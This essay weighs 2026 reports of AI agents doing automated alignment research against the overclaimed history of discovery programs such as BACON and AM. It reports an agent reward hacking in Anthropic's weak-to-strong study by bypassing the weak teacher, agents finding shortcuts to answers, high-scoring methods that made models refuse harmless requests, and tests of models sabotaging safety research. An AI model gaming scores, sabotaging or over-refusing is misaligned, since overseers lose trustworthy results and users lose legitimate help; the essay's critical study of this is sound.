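# Judging AI-automated alignment research by the history of overclaimed machine discovery

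## Automated alignment research and the older programs that claimed discoveries

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, reported that AI agents had run alignment studies largely on their own and had outscored human researchers on some problems. An AI agent here is a language model equipped with tools, which writes and runs code, reads the output and chooses the next step. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction.

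Since the 1970s, long before language models, computer scientists have presented "discovery programs" that they credited with scientific or mathematical discoveries. Later readers often found that the result was already known, that people had done much of the selecting, or that the program's makers had designed and graded the test themselves. Anyone deciding how far to trust an automated alignment researcher can raise the same doubts. They are harder to settle in alignment because the true answer is often unavailable.

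### What alignment researchers work on

Many alignment problems are easy to describe. A chatbot gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees with it (sycophancy). An assistant obeys an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page it is reading (prompt injection). A model gives the right answer to a plain question but a false one under pressure (deception). Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten such failures in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. All ten already had public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule.

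Other problems concern systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Developers train models partly by showing them good answers, which works only while somebody can tell good answers from bad ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for people to read. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and they study a small-scale version of it called weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of training examples, some of them wrongly. The experimenters train a larger, stronger model on those labels and test it. The strong model does only as well as the weak one if it copies the labels, mistakes included, but does better if it learns the pattern behind the correct ones. Training the same strong model on correct labels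 gives the upper limit.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (fully supervised strong model's score − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test items right, the strong model trained on correct labels gets 80%, and the student gets 75%. The student has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.75. The experimenters can calculate this only because they have the correct labels, which nobody would have in the situation the exercise imitates.

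### Why developers want agents to do the work

One reason is a shortage of researchers' time. Chen and colleagues describe a slow process in which someone has to propose a fix, run the experiment, and then check that the fix holds on unfamiliar cases and has not made the model worse at other tasks. In their study, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour.

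The other reason is speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of task models can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes; two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation by mid-August, but warns that this kind of activity is easier to count than to interpret. If agents speed up model development while only people do alignment research, safety work will fall behind.

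That argument is sound, but it does not show that agents will speed up both kinds of work equally. Anthropic concedes that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems, where progress is harder to verify. Slowing AI development is another remedy. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower capability gains so that risk prevention has time to keep up. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported a similar call from OpenAI's Sam Altman. A slowdown is compatible with automated research, and the companies want both. Some critics doubt that the combination is enough. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that very low risk requires many years of slowdown,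 even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to accelerate safety research with AI.

### What the laboratories plan

OpenAI was the first of the large laboratories to propose automating alignment research. In August 2022 its alignment team described a plan to train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and finally train models to do alignment research. In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a "Superalignment" team whose first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

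The goal returned in a broader form in October 2025. Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that Altman had set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements. It defines that goal as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. The target date for the fully automated researcher is now March 2028. OpenAI does not plan to build a separate system for alignment because it reasons that an automated AI researcher can also be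 an automated alignment researcher.

In April 2026, Anthropic set nine copies of Claude to work on weak-to-strong supervision. In August it published the study of ten alignment failures and a trial in which a weaker Claude model tried to correct an early version of a stronger one. The trial indicates the company's direction, since Anthropic might want Claude to align its own successors directly once it is better at alignment research than the best people. In the near term, the company plans to improve Claude's ability to measure subtle failures and to run further trials on production-grade models. It is also asking for limits, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among Amodei's proposed principles for legislation a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and build their successors unaided.

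Google DeepMind's position is less explicit. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Shah and Farquhar (2026) of its AGI Safety and Alignment Team, gives no target for automating alignment research. It does describe automated tools, including agents that show safety researchers how a technique has changed a model's behaviour. Shah and Farquhar also want near-future Gemini models to be aligned, partly because those models might end up driving AI research. An undated third-party directory page, *Google Deepmind*, lists automated alignment research as the work of one of the team's engineering groups.

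*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work these plans cover into three kinds. Empirical research means designing and running experiments towards a given aim. Conceptual research means working out what the aim should be and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular system more aligned, for instance by preparing its training data. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research, and considers it often the hardest part of what is now treated as empirical work. Anthropic's experiments are mostly empirical and direct work, so an agent that does well in them may still be bad at deciding what to measure.

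### The older discovery programs

DENDRAL began at Stanford in 1965 as a program for chemists. It worked out which structures a molecule could have from its mass spectrum, the pattern of fragments left when the molecule breaks apart in an instrument. The claim to discovery came with an extension, Meta-DENDRAL, which inferred general rules of fragmentation from examples. In 1976 its makers published rules for a family of steroids in a chemistry journal and presented them as new to the field.

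In his Stanford dissertation, *AM*, Lenat (1976) described a program of the same name that explored elementary mathematics. It started with 115 simple concepts about sets and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for forming new concepts and judging which deserved attention. One heuristic was to look at the inputs for which a function gives an extreme result. Applied to the divisors of a number, it picks out the numbers with the fewest divisors, which are the primes. Lenat reported that AM reached the natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation. He also wrote that it had found no mathematics new to humanity "purely on its own", though it had inspired a little. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but that this promise was not borne out.

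Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed BACON at Carnegie Mellon from the late 1970s to look for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, the program tried their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. It repeated this step until it found a value that stayed constant. Given the planets' distances from the sun and their orbital periods, it found that the cube of the distance divided by the square of the period is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. Its developers credited it with rediscovering several laws of physics and chemistry, and offered it as a model of how scientists find them.

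EURISKO was Lenat's successor to AM, and Haase describes it as an attempt to explain and repair AM's problems. It could revise its own heuristics as well as its concepts. Lenat credited it with designs for three-dimensional circuits and, most famously, with the fleets that won a national tournament of the war game *Traveller* in 1981 and 1982.

Robot scientists combined programs of this kind with laboratory equipment. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues announced that their robot Adam had formed hypotheses about which yeast genes encode certain enzymes and tested them by growing yeast. They said this made Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. In 2023 a team in Berkeley, California, claimed that its A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days.

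The language-model "AI scientists" date from 2024, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist. The system proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote the code, ran the experiments, drafted a paper and reviewed it, for about $15 a paper. Sakana AI presented it as the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery. In 2025 Google introduced an AI "co-scientist" that proposes hypotheses, chiefly in biomedicine. Automated alignment researchers are similar systems built from the same kind of model.

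### Three ways a discovery can shrink

In rediscovery, a program reaches a result that people already knew, and this is offered as evidence that it can make discoveries. Suppose a teenager notices that flour fried in butter thickens a sauce without lumps, and tells her family she has invented something. Cooks have made this mixture, called a roux, for centuries. Her family still has some evidence that she can discover things, but it is weaker evidence if she had a cookery book in her room.

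Human selection means the choices people make about problems, data, representations, runs or outputs that shape what a program appears to have found. Suppose a man fixes a motion-triggered camera to his garden fence, and over a month it takes four thousand photographs, most of them of leaves. He enters the one of a diving kingfisher in a competition and gives the camera all the credit, even though he chose where to put the camera, when to run it and which picture to enter.

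In self-grading, the judge of a result is the system that produced it, a related model, or the system's developers. If a driving school examines its own pupils and advertises that 98% of them pass, they may well be excellent drivers, but the pass rate is poor evidence of it. It would not be much better evidence if a relative of the instructor examined them instead.

A result that fits any of these patterns may still be true, but an outsider can learn less from it about the program. How much less depends on details that the first announcement often omits.

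### Terms for tests and scores

Ground truth is the correct answer that anyone can check a result against, regardless of opinion. In weak-to-strong supervision, the correct labels are the ground truth. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the property one cares about. For example, a model's score on a deception benchmark is a proxy for its honesty in use.

A gradable task is one whose success people can score by an agreed procedure, even if they disagree about what the score shows. They may, for example, accept a model's score on a deception benchmark but disagree about whether the model is honest. A hard-to-supervise task, by contrast, lacks clear criteria of success, and human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Chen and colleagues put scalable oversight in this class. Weak-to-strong supervision makes part of scalable oversight gradable, but it uses a small model as a proxy for a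 human.

A held-out test is one that the researcher, human or AI, does not see while developing a method. It guards against methods that work only on the cases used to develop them. This protection weakens as researchers use the test's results to choose among methods. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further, so they relied on a different evaluation as the final test of that method.

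Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. In Anthropic's April experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. It told the strong model to give that answer and bypassed the weak teacher, so a high score would not have measured how well the strong model learned from weak supervision. The experimenters caught this and disqualified the entry.

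### What to ask of a reported success

When a company reports that its agent has solved an alignment problem, it usually claims both that the method works and that the agent can do research. These claims need different evidence. A developer who only wants to use the method may hardly care whether it is new, but someone deciding whether to give the agent the next, harder problem needs to know. The questions below start with those a reader can answer from the report and the existing literature, then move to those that need access to records or new experiments.

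1. What did the agent do, on which models, and by what measure did it succeed?
2. Is the result new, or had someone published it, or something close to it, before?
3. Which choices did people make before, during and after the run, and how many failed attempts lie behind the one on show?
4. Who set the test, who marked it, and could the agent have raised its score by reward hacking?
5. Have outsiders been able to check the result, and did it survive?
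6. What would show that the result is true? Where no ground truth exists, how does the agent perform on test problems whose answers the examiners know and the agent does not?
7. How much should the result count in an overall safety assessment, a judgement built from many pieces of evidence of how likely an AI system is to be dangerously misaligned?

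## What automated alignment researchers have been reported to achieve

Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's two studies from 2026. In the April study, on weak-to-strong supervision, AI agents scored about four times as high as two human researchers. In the August study, on ten alignment failures, the agents outscored proposals from 28 people who work on AI safety. In both studies the people worked under tighter limits than the agents, so the scores mean little without knowing how each comparison was set up.

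### Weak-to-strong supervision, April 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, a weak teacher with about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a strong student with about four billion. The pair suited the experiment because the student was much more capable than the teacher, the teacher still did better than guessing, and each training run took under two hours.

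Every task was a choice between two answers. In chat, the model picked the better of two replies to a user. In mathematics and coding, it judged whether a proposed solution was correct. Each testbed had one set of examples for training the teacher, another for training the student, and two for testing. One test set resembled the training data, and the other came from a different source or was harder. In coding, for instance, the training problems ranged from easy to medium, and the harder test set ranged from medium-hard to very hard.

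The agents developed their methods only on the chat data. Wen and colleagues reserved mathematics and coding for later checks, because the agents kept finding ways to get the answers in those domains without learning anything from the teacher.

For the human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The simplest trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. A third draws answers out of the student without the teacher's labels, and the fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on the chat data.

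The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, some standard tools for training models, and the code for the human-tuned methods. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could copy one another's code. They had no access to the correct labels. To test an idea, an agent sent its student's predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR, and there was no limit on how often it could do this. The researchers didn't prescribe a sequence of steps, but they gave each agent a short, vague direction to start from. One example, given by Clark in *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with methods that need no labels.

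After five days and 800 agent-hours in total, the best PGR stood at 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour. To see the size of the difference, take the invented figures from the previous section, where the teacher gets 60% of test items right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80%:

- At a PGR of 0.23, the student scores 60 + 0.23 × 20 = 64.6%.
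- At a PGR of 0.97, the student scores 60 + 0.97 × 20 = 79.4%.

So the agents found a way to train a student on flawed labels that worked almost as well as training it on correct ones.

Wen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is "already practical". Their two scores allow only a loose comparison between agents and people. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, whereas the agents were free to invent new ones. The study is better evidence of what $18,000 of agent time can buy than of how an agent compares with a person hour for hour, though the former may be more useful to a laboratory that is short of researchers.

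### What the agents came up with

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of them, Overlap Density, scored 0.75 by throwing away half of the teacher's labels. It relies on the fact that a language model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that it treats as similar. The method works as follows:

1. Run every training example through the strong model, before any training, and record its list of numbers.
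2. Check whether the teacher's label for each example matches the labels of its nearest neighbours. If nine of the ten most similar examples carry the same label, it is probably sound. If nine carry the opposite label, the teacher has more likely made a mistake.
3. Add three further checks: whether a simple statistical model can predict the label from the numbers, whether the example has many close neighbours, and whether the teacher was fairly confident without being certain.
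4. Combine the four results into one score, keep the better half of the examples, and train the student on those.

The strong model's own sense of which examples belong together thus helps to catch the weak teacher's errors, and nobody needs the correct labels.

MDL Curriculum, which scored 0.68, is simpler still. It trains the student on the half of the labels that the teacher is most confident about, then continues on the full set in smaller steps. The method that scored 0.93 is much more elaborate. Among other things, it shows the student each pair of replies in both orders and favours versions of the student whose choice stays the same. A model that prefers whichever reply comes first is not judging quality, and the experimenter can detect this without knowing which reply is better.

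Most of these ideas are intelligible to a machine-learning researcher, and Wen and colleagues write that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than devising them would have. This doesn't establish how new the ideas are or how well they generalize. The best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on coding, but a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 gave no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem that was unusually easy to automate, since the agents could measure their progress with a single objective score. It did not present the agents as general-purpose alignment scientists.

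### Ten alignment failures, August 2026

The second study covered ten problems rather than one. Chen and colleagues asked agents to devise training methods that would reduce a small model's behavioral failures, one failure at a time. They used five open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, and paired each failure with a model that had plenty of room to improve on it.

Each run began with a literature survey. Four agents searched for earlier work and wrote up every method they found as a recipe that another agent could follow. Five researcher agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel through the same loop:

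1. Read the survey and the leaderboard of results so far, search the web, and choose an idea.
2. Write a short paper describing the method, before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to another Claude model, which approves or blocks it.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, which scores it and posts the result.

The agent then started a new session, keeping only a file of notes on what it had learned. A run lasted up to 48 hours, or until scores stopped rising. For most failures, the agents tried between 150 and about 220 methods.

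The code check enforced two main rules. Agents could not train on benchmark questions, because the model might learn the answers. They also could not use Claude or any larger model to write training data. Without that rule, an agent could have trained the small model to imitate Claude's well-behaved answers. This might work very well, but only if a better-behaved model already exists to copy. Nearly three-quarters of the agents' methods instead used text that the target model had generated.

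The winning method for deception, for example, first asks the small model factual questions in a neutral way and records its answers. It then adds pressure, such as an offer of a $200 tip for saying what the user wants to hear, and trains the model to give the same answers as before. Other training examples pair two prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model learns to agree with the true statement and correct the false one. If it had been trained only on false statements, it might have learned to contradict every statement. The best human proposal for deception had the same core idea.

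### How the agents' score worked

Each failure had between three and five benchmarks for the agents to improve on. For every benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the room for improvement a method had used up:

share of gap closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained model's score)

This resembles the PGR, except that the upper limit is a perfect score. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of the shares (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product).

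Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third. The ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is 32%. If the third benchmark does not improve, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore cannot get a good score by doing well on the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one. Chen and colleagues also gave agents a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but almost none of it on two related ones, and results on one of those two got worse.

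By this measure, the agents made progress on every failure, but the amount varied widely. The table combines Chen and colleagues' figures for the size of each improvement and the time the agents took to overtake the best human proposal.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | 0.0 |
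| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57% | No human ideas |
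| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to the user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

Making a model safer is easy if it no longer has to be useful, so the evaluator also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It disqualified a method only if a score fell by clearly more than chance could explain, which meant a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points with a few hundred questions per test. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, and on five failures the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The check ruled out a collapse in ability but allowed losses that a developer would probably notice.

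For a final test, Chen and colleagues used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model plays a user who tries to draw out the bad behaviour over several turns, and a judge rates the worst moment in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. In three-turn audits, the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The deception score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to a perfect score of 1, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. Deception still improved, but the 82% figure overstates by how much.

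### The comparison with 28 researchers

For the human side of the August study, 28 researchers wrote 30 ideas. Chen and colleagues recruited them through Surge AI, a company that supplies expert data. The recruits averaged two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify what the model should learn, where the training data would come from and how to prepare it. They could use AI tools to find papers and help with the writing, but the ideas had to be their own. A second expert reviewed every proposal.

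Chen and colleagues then turned the ideas into code and trained the target model three times on each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The time for reward hacking is given as 0.0 hours because every human idea for it scored zero.

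The people never saw a result, so they could not correct a badly chosen setting that had made their method fail and try again. The agents received a score after every attempt and could read one another's. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which pushes it upwards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

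The size of the agents' lead on deception depends on which people and which ideas one compares. In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, against 20% for the average human proposal. However, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, even though the agents ran more than 150 experiments and the person who proposed the human method could run none.

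Chen and colleagues also started some agents from a human idea, which did not improve the results. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, at least where people have already settled the goal and the tests. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), makes a slightly narrower claim. Its title drops "Reliably" and limits the result to well-characterised failures, and its abstract describes the human proposals as "one-shot methods".

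### Larger models, and Claude training Claude

A method that fixes one failure in a tiny model may cause another or fail to work on the models people use. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two bigger experiments, on open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each, twelve agents worked for a week to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once, using Petri audits instead of benchmarks. The average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one.

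The agents in these runs could find much stronger methods, but the resulting models refused harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got more than twice the score of the best accepted one, but the evaluator rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 involved this problem. Chen and colleagues had expected it and set a limit on refusals in advance. Without that limit, the headline result would have been a much higher score for a worse model.

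In the trial that had a weaker Claude model correct a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, and it had to address all ten failures together.

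In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best solution closed 65% of the gap between the early version and a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after full production training. The best solution used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, and Anthropic calculated that it was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure.

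That ratio overstates what the agent achieved. Production training has to deal with far more than ten failures, and Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not apply to alignment overall. The audit was a separate final test for the small models, but here Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to decide what to try next, so the 65% comes from the same audit that guided its choices. Even so, a slightly weaker model got most of the way to the released model's score in under three days, which is a good reason to run a more demanding version of the trial.

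### Reports from other organisations

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, do not appear to have published a comparable experiment, though they have published related work.

OpenAI's figures cover its research as a whole. According to Gear Live (2026), the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them by mid-August, and the top tenth were spending over $7,000. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. These figures measure activity, and a laboratory could double its experiments without learning anything new about alignment. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

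Google DeepMind's nearest equivalents are tools for its human researchers. Besides the agents that compare a model before and after a change, Shah and Farquhar describe Gram, an automated auditor based on Petri that looks for signs of sabotage and tries to trace their cause. The UK institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI company. The test matters a good deal to anyone who wants to hand such research to agents, but it does not measure their skill at alignment research.

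Academic groups have mostly examined AI research in general. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier work into automatically scored tasks, including the April study, and open-ended research that people review. Agents have done well on the scored tasks, beating human experts at some, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. There is less evidence of success in open-ended research. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a successor to Sakana AI's system, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. A system called Zochi had a paper accepted at a major language-research conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript.

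Kirgis and colleagues found peer review too inconsistent to settle the matter, so they devised a different test. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 in model fees to answer each one. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had done so well in Anthropic's August study. It completed all the engineering without help, but the original authors gave its two papers overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agent had tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and stopped with more than half of its budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly the same ways.

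Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but the contrast with the August study is hard to dismiss. Opus 4.8 outscored experienced researchers when it was scored on a leaderboard, but did badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) similarly found that people still played a pivotal part when agents created benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from human ideas, but their agents started with existing benchmarks.

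Anthropic has released the code for both of its studies. The April experiment cost $18,000, which many university groups could afford, but no outside group appears to have published a replication of it. It is less clear whether anyone has repeated the August study.

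## Is the result new? What rediscovery does and does not show

An agent that produces a working method may have invented it, assembled it from published parts, or remembered it from a paper. The method works equally well in each case, but a reader can conclude different things about the agent. Critics of the early discovery programs argued about this for years, and most of their points also apply to language models.

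A rediscovery test gives a program a problem that people have already solved and checks whether it reaches the same solution. The test is appealing because the examiners know the right answer. But the program's makers know it too, and may have built most of it into the program or the data, in which case passing the test would not show that the program can make discoveries.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

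BACON looked for laws by trying ratios and products until one stayed constant. Its first version, BACON.1, received the distances (D) and orbital periods (P) of three imaginary planets. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program and set out its run:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
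| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

1. D and P rise together, so the program tries their ratio, D/P, which falls from 1 to 0.333.
2. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P, which rises from 1 to 3.
3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P². This equals 1 for every planet, and the search ends.

The program reaches Kepler's law in three steps without any astronomy. However, as Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out, BACON's developers acknowledged that they had contrived the data to fit the law exactly. He also found another equation that fits all three planets:

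P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10

Heeffer says BACON.1 did not find this equation because its developers had set up the rules to find Kepler's. That is a little harsh. A quadratic has three adjustable numbers and can pass through any three points with different distances, so it was bound to fit the data. The two formulas disagree sharply for a real planet such as Mercury, whose distance from the sun is 0.387 times the Earth's. Kepler's law gives Mercury a year of 88 days, while the quadratic gives about minus nine days. BACON's preference for multiplying and dividing led it to the better formula, but its developers supplied that preference, and nothing in the three rows of data supported Kepler's law over the quadratic.

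The search was also very small. In Miller and Banerjee's reconstruction, a run just long enough to reach Kepler's law can produce only ten relations in all, and someone had already chosen distance and period as the two quantities to compare.

A later version, BACON.3, could tolerate some noise and worked with figures for the six planets Kepler knew, including distances close to his own. But it was given angles measured as if from the sun instead of periods, and Heeffer found no table of such angles in the book where Kepler announced the law.

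### The law of refraction

The developers gave BACON.4 more help. Light bends when it passes from one substance into another. The sine of the angle at which it arrives, divided by the sine of the angle at which it continues, is always the same for a given pair of substances. Scholars measured these angles for about fifteen centuries before anyone found the rule. BACON.4 started with a nine-row table that already listed the sines, so it only had to divide one column by the other to find a constant ratio of 0.75 for water and 0.68 for oil.

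The developers conceded in a note that the program had no rules for considering sines and that they had told it to examine them. For BACON.5 they instead supplied the lengths of two sides of a right-angled triangle, whose ratio, as Heeffer remarks, is the sine.

The table's ratios are also upside down. Light entering water from a vacuum bends towards the perpendicular, so the second sine should be the smaller one. As Heeffer reproduces it, the table contains sines of 1.039, 1.152 and 1.273, although no angle has a sine above 1. Nobody can have measured those rows, which look as if they were calculated from the law that the program was supposed to discover.

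Heeffer then looked at the data that scholars did have. For most of that time the standard source was a set of tables by Ptolemy, from the second century. For light passing from air into water, an angle of 10° becomes 8°, 20° becomes 15.5°, and so on up to 80°, which becomes 50°. If n is the first angle divided by ten and r is the second angle, all eight entries fit this formula exactly:

r = (33n − n²)/4

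The entries in Ptolemy's table rise by 7.5, then 7, then 6.5 degrees, each step half a degree smaller than the last, which does not match the sine law. Heeffer attributes this pattern to Ptolemy smoothing his measurements, an old practice in astronomical tables. Kepler noticed the same regularity in a nearly identical medieval table and concluded that its compiler had adjusted the figures. An early version of BACON.5 could fit curves of this kind, so on the historical data it should have found the smoothing rule and reported it as a law of nature.

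### AM and the bag

AM, Lenat's mathematics program, started with a stock of concepts that included the bag, a collection in which repetition matters but order does not. For example, the prime factors of 12 form the bag 2, 2, 3. A set would reduce them to 2 and 3, and an ordered list would treat 2 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 2 × 2 as different factorisations.

In 1983, Lenat conceded in *EURISKO* that "little significance can be attached" to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because the program already had the bag, the natural way to represent the numbers that go into a sum or a product. AM did not contain arithmetic, so it had not simply looked up the result. But mathematicians know that the bag is useful because they already know arithmetic. A list of starting concepts can therefore supply a good part of the answer without appearing to.

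Lenat also proposed a stricter standard, that a discovery program should make at least a few useful discoveries new to humanity. By his own account, AM did not do well at this.

### The defence that these were models of discovery

BACON's developers could answer that novelty was not their goal. They wrote that they were more concerned with describing and explaining scientific discovery than with saying how scientists should do it. If so, rediscovery is the right test, because a model of Kepler's reasoning should reach the same result he did.

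A rediscovery of Kepler's third law should also start where Kepler started and follow something like his path. Heeffer argues that BACON does neither. Kepler had the observations he needed for seventeen years before he found the law. He thought of it on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a faulty calculation, and came back to it on 15 May. He usually took a proportion from geometry or music and checked it against the observations, whereas BACON began with the observations. When Kepler studied refraction, he drew a diagram, tried eleven ratios between its lines, and rejected them all. Heeffer thinks this was the right method and that Kepler was unlucky in his choice of lines.

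Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected more generally that BACON and similar programs start from representations that people have coded by hand, so they skip the work of making sense of raw information. For Kepler's law, that work includes seeing that distance and period belong in the same table. Lenat had advised researchers in 1983 to avoid mature fields, even if they only wanted to study discovery, because a good notation already contains much of what people have learned, and a program that starts with it will make discovery look too easy.

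Still, BACON was good at finding a formula once somebody had chosen the right quantities, though it was disputed whether this amounted to scientific discovery. Heeffer accepts that it finds some laws in the data it is given, and Miller and Banerjee's tests suggest that the method is better than its reputation. They added noise to data generated from the ideal gas law, and their improved version of BACON recovered the true values about ten times as accurately as PySR, a modern equation-finding program. They counted a law as found if any one combination of settings produced it, which is generous.

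### When a success is evidence

A likelihood ratio makes the objection precise:

likelihood ratio = chance of success if the system is capable ÷ chance of success if it is not

After a success, a reader multiplies her earlier odds that the system is capable by this ratio. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a system can do original research, or odds of 1 to 4. A capable system would pass a certain test 80% of the time, and an incapable one would pass by chance 5% of the time. The ratio is 16, so a pass raises the odds to 4 to 1 and her confidence to 80%.

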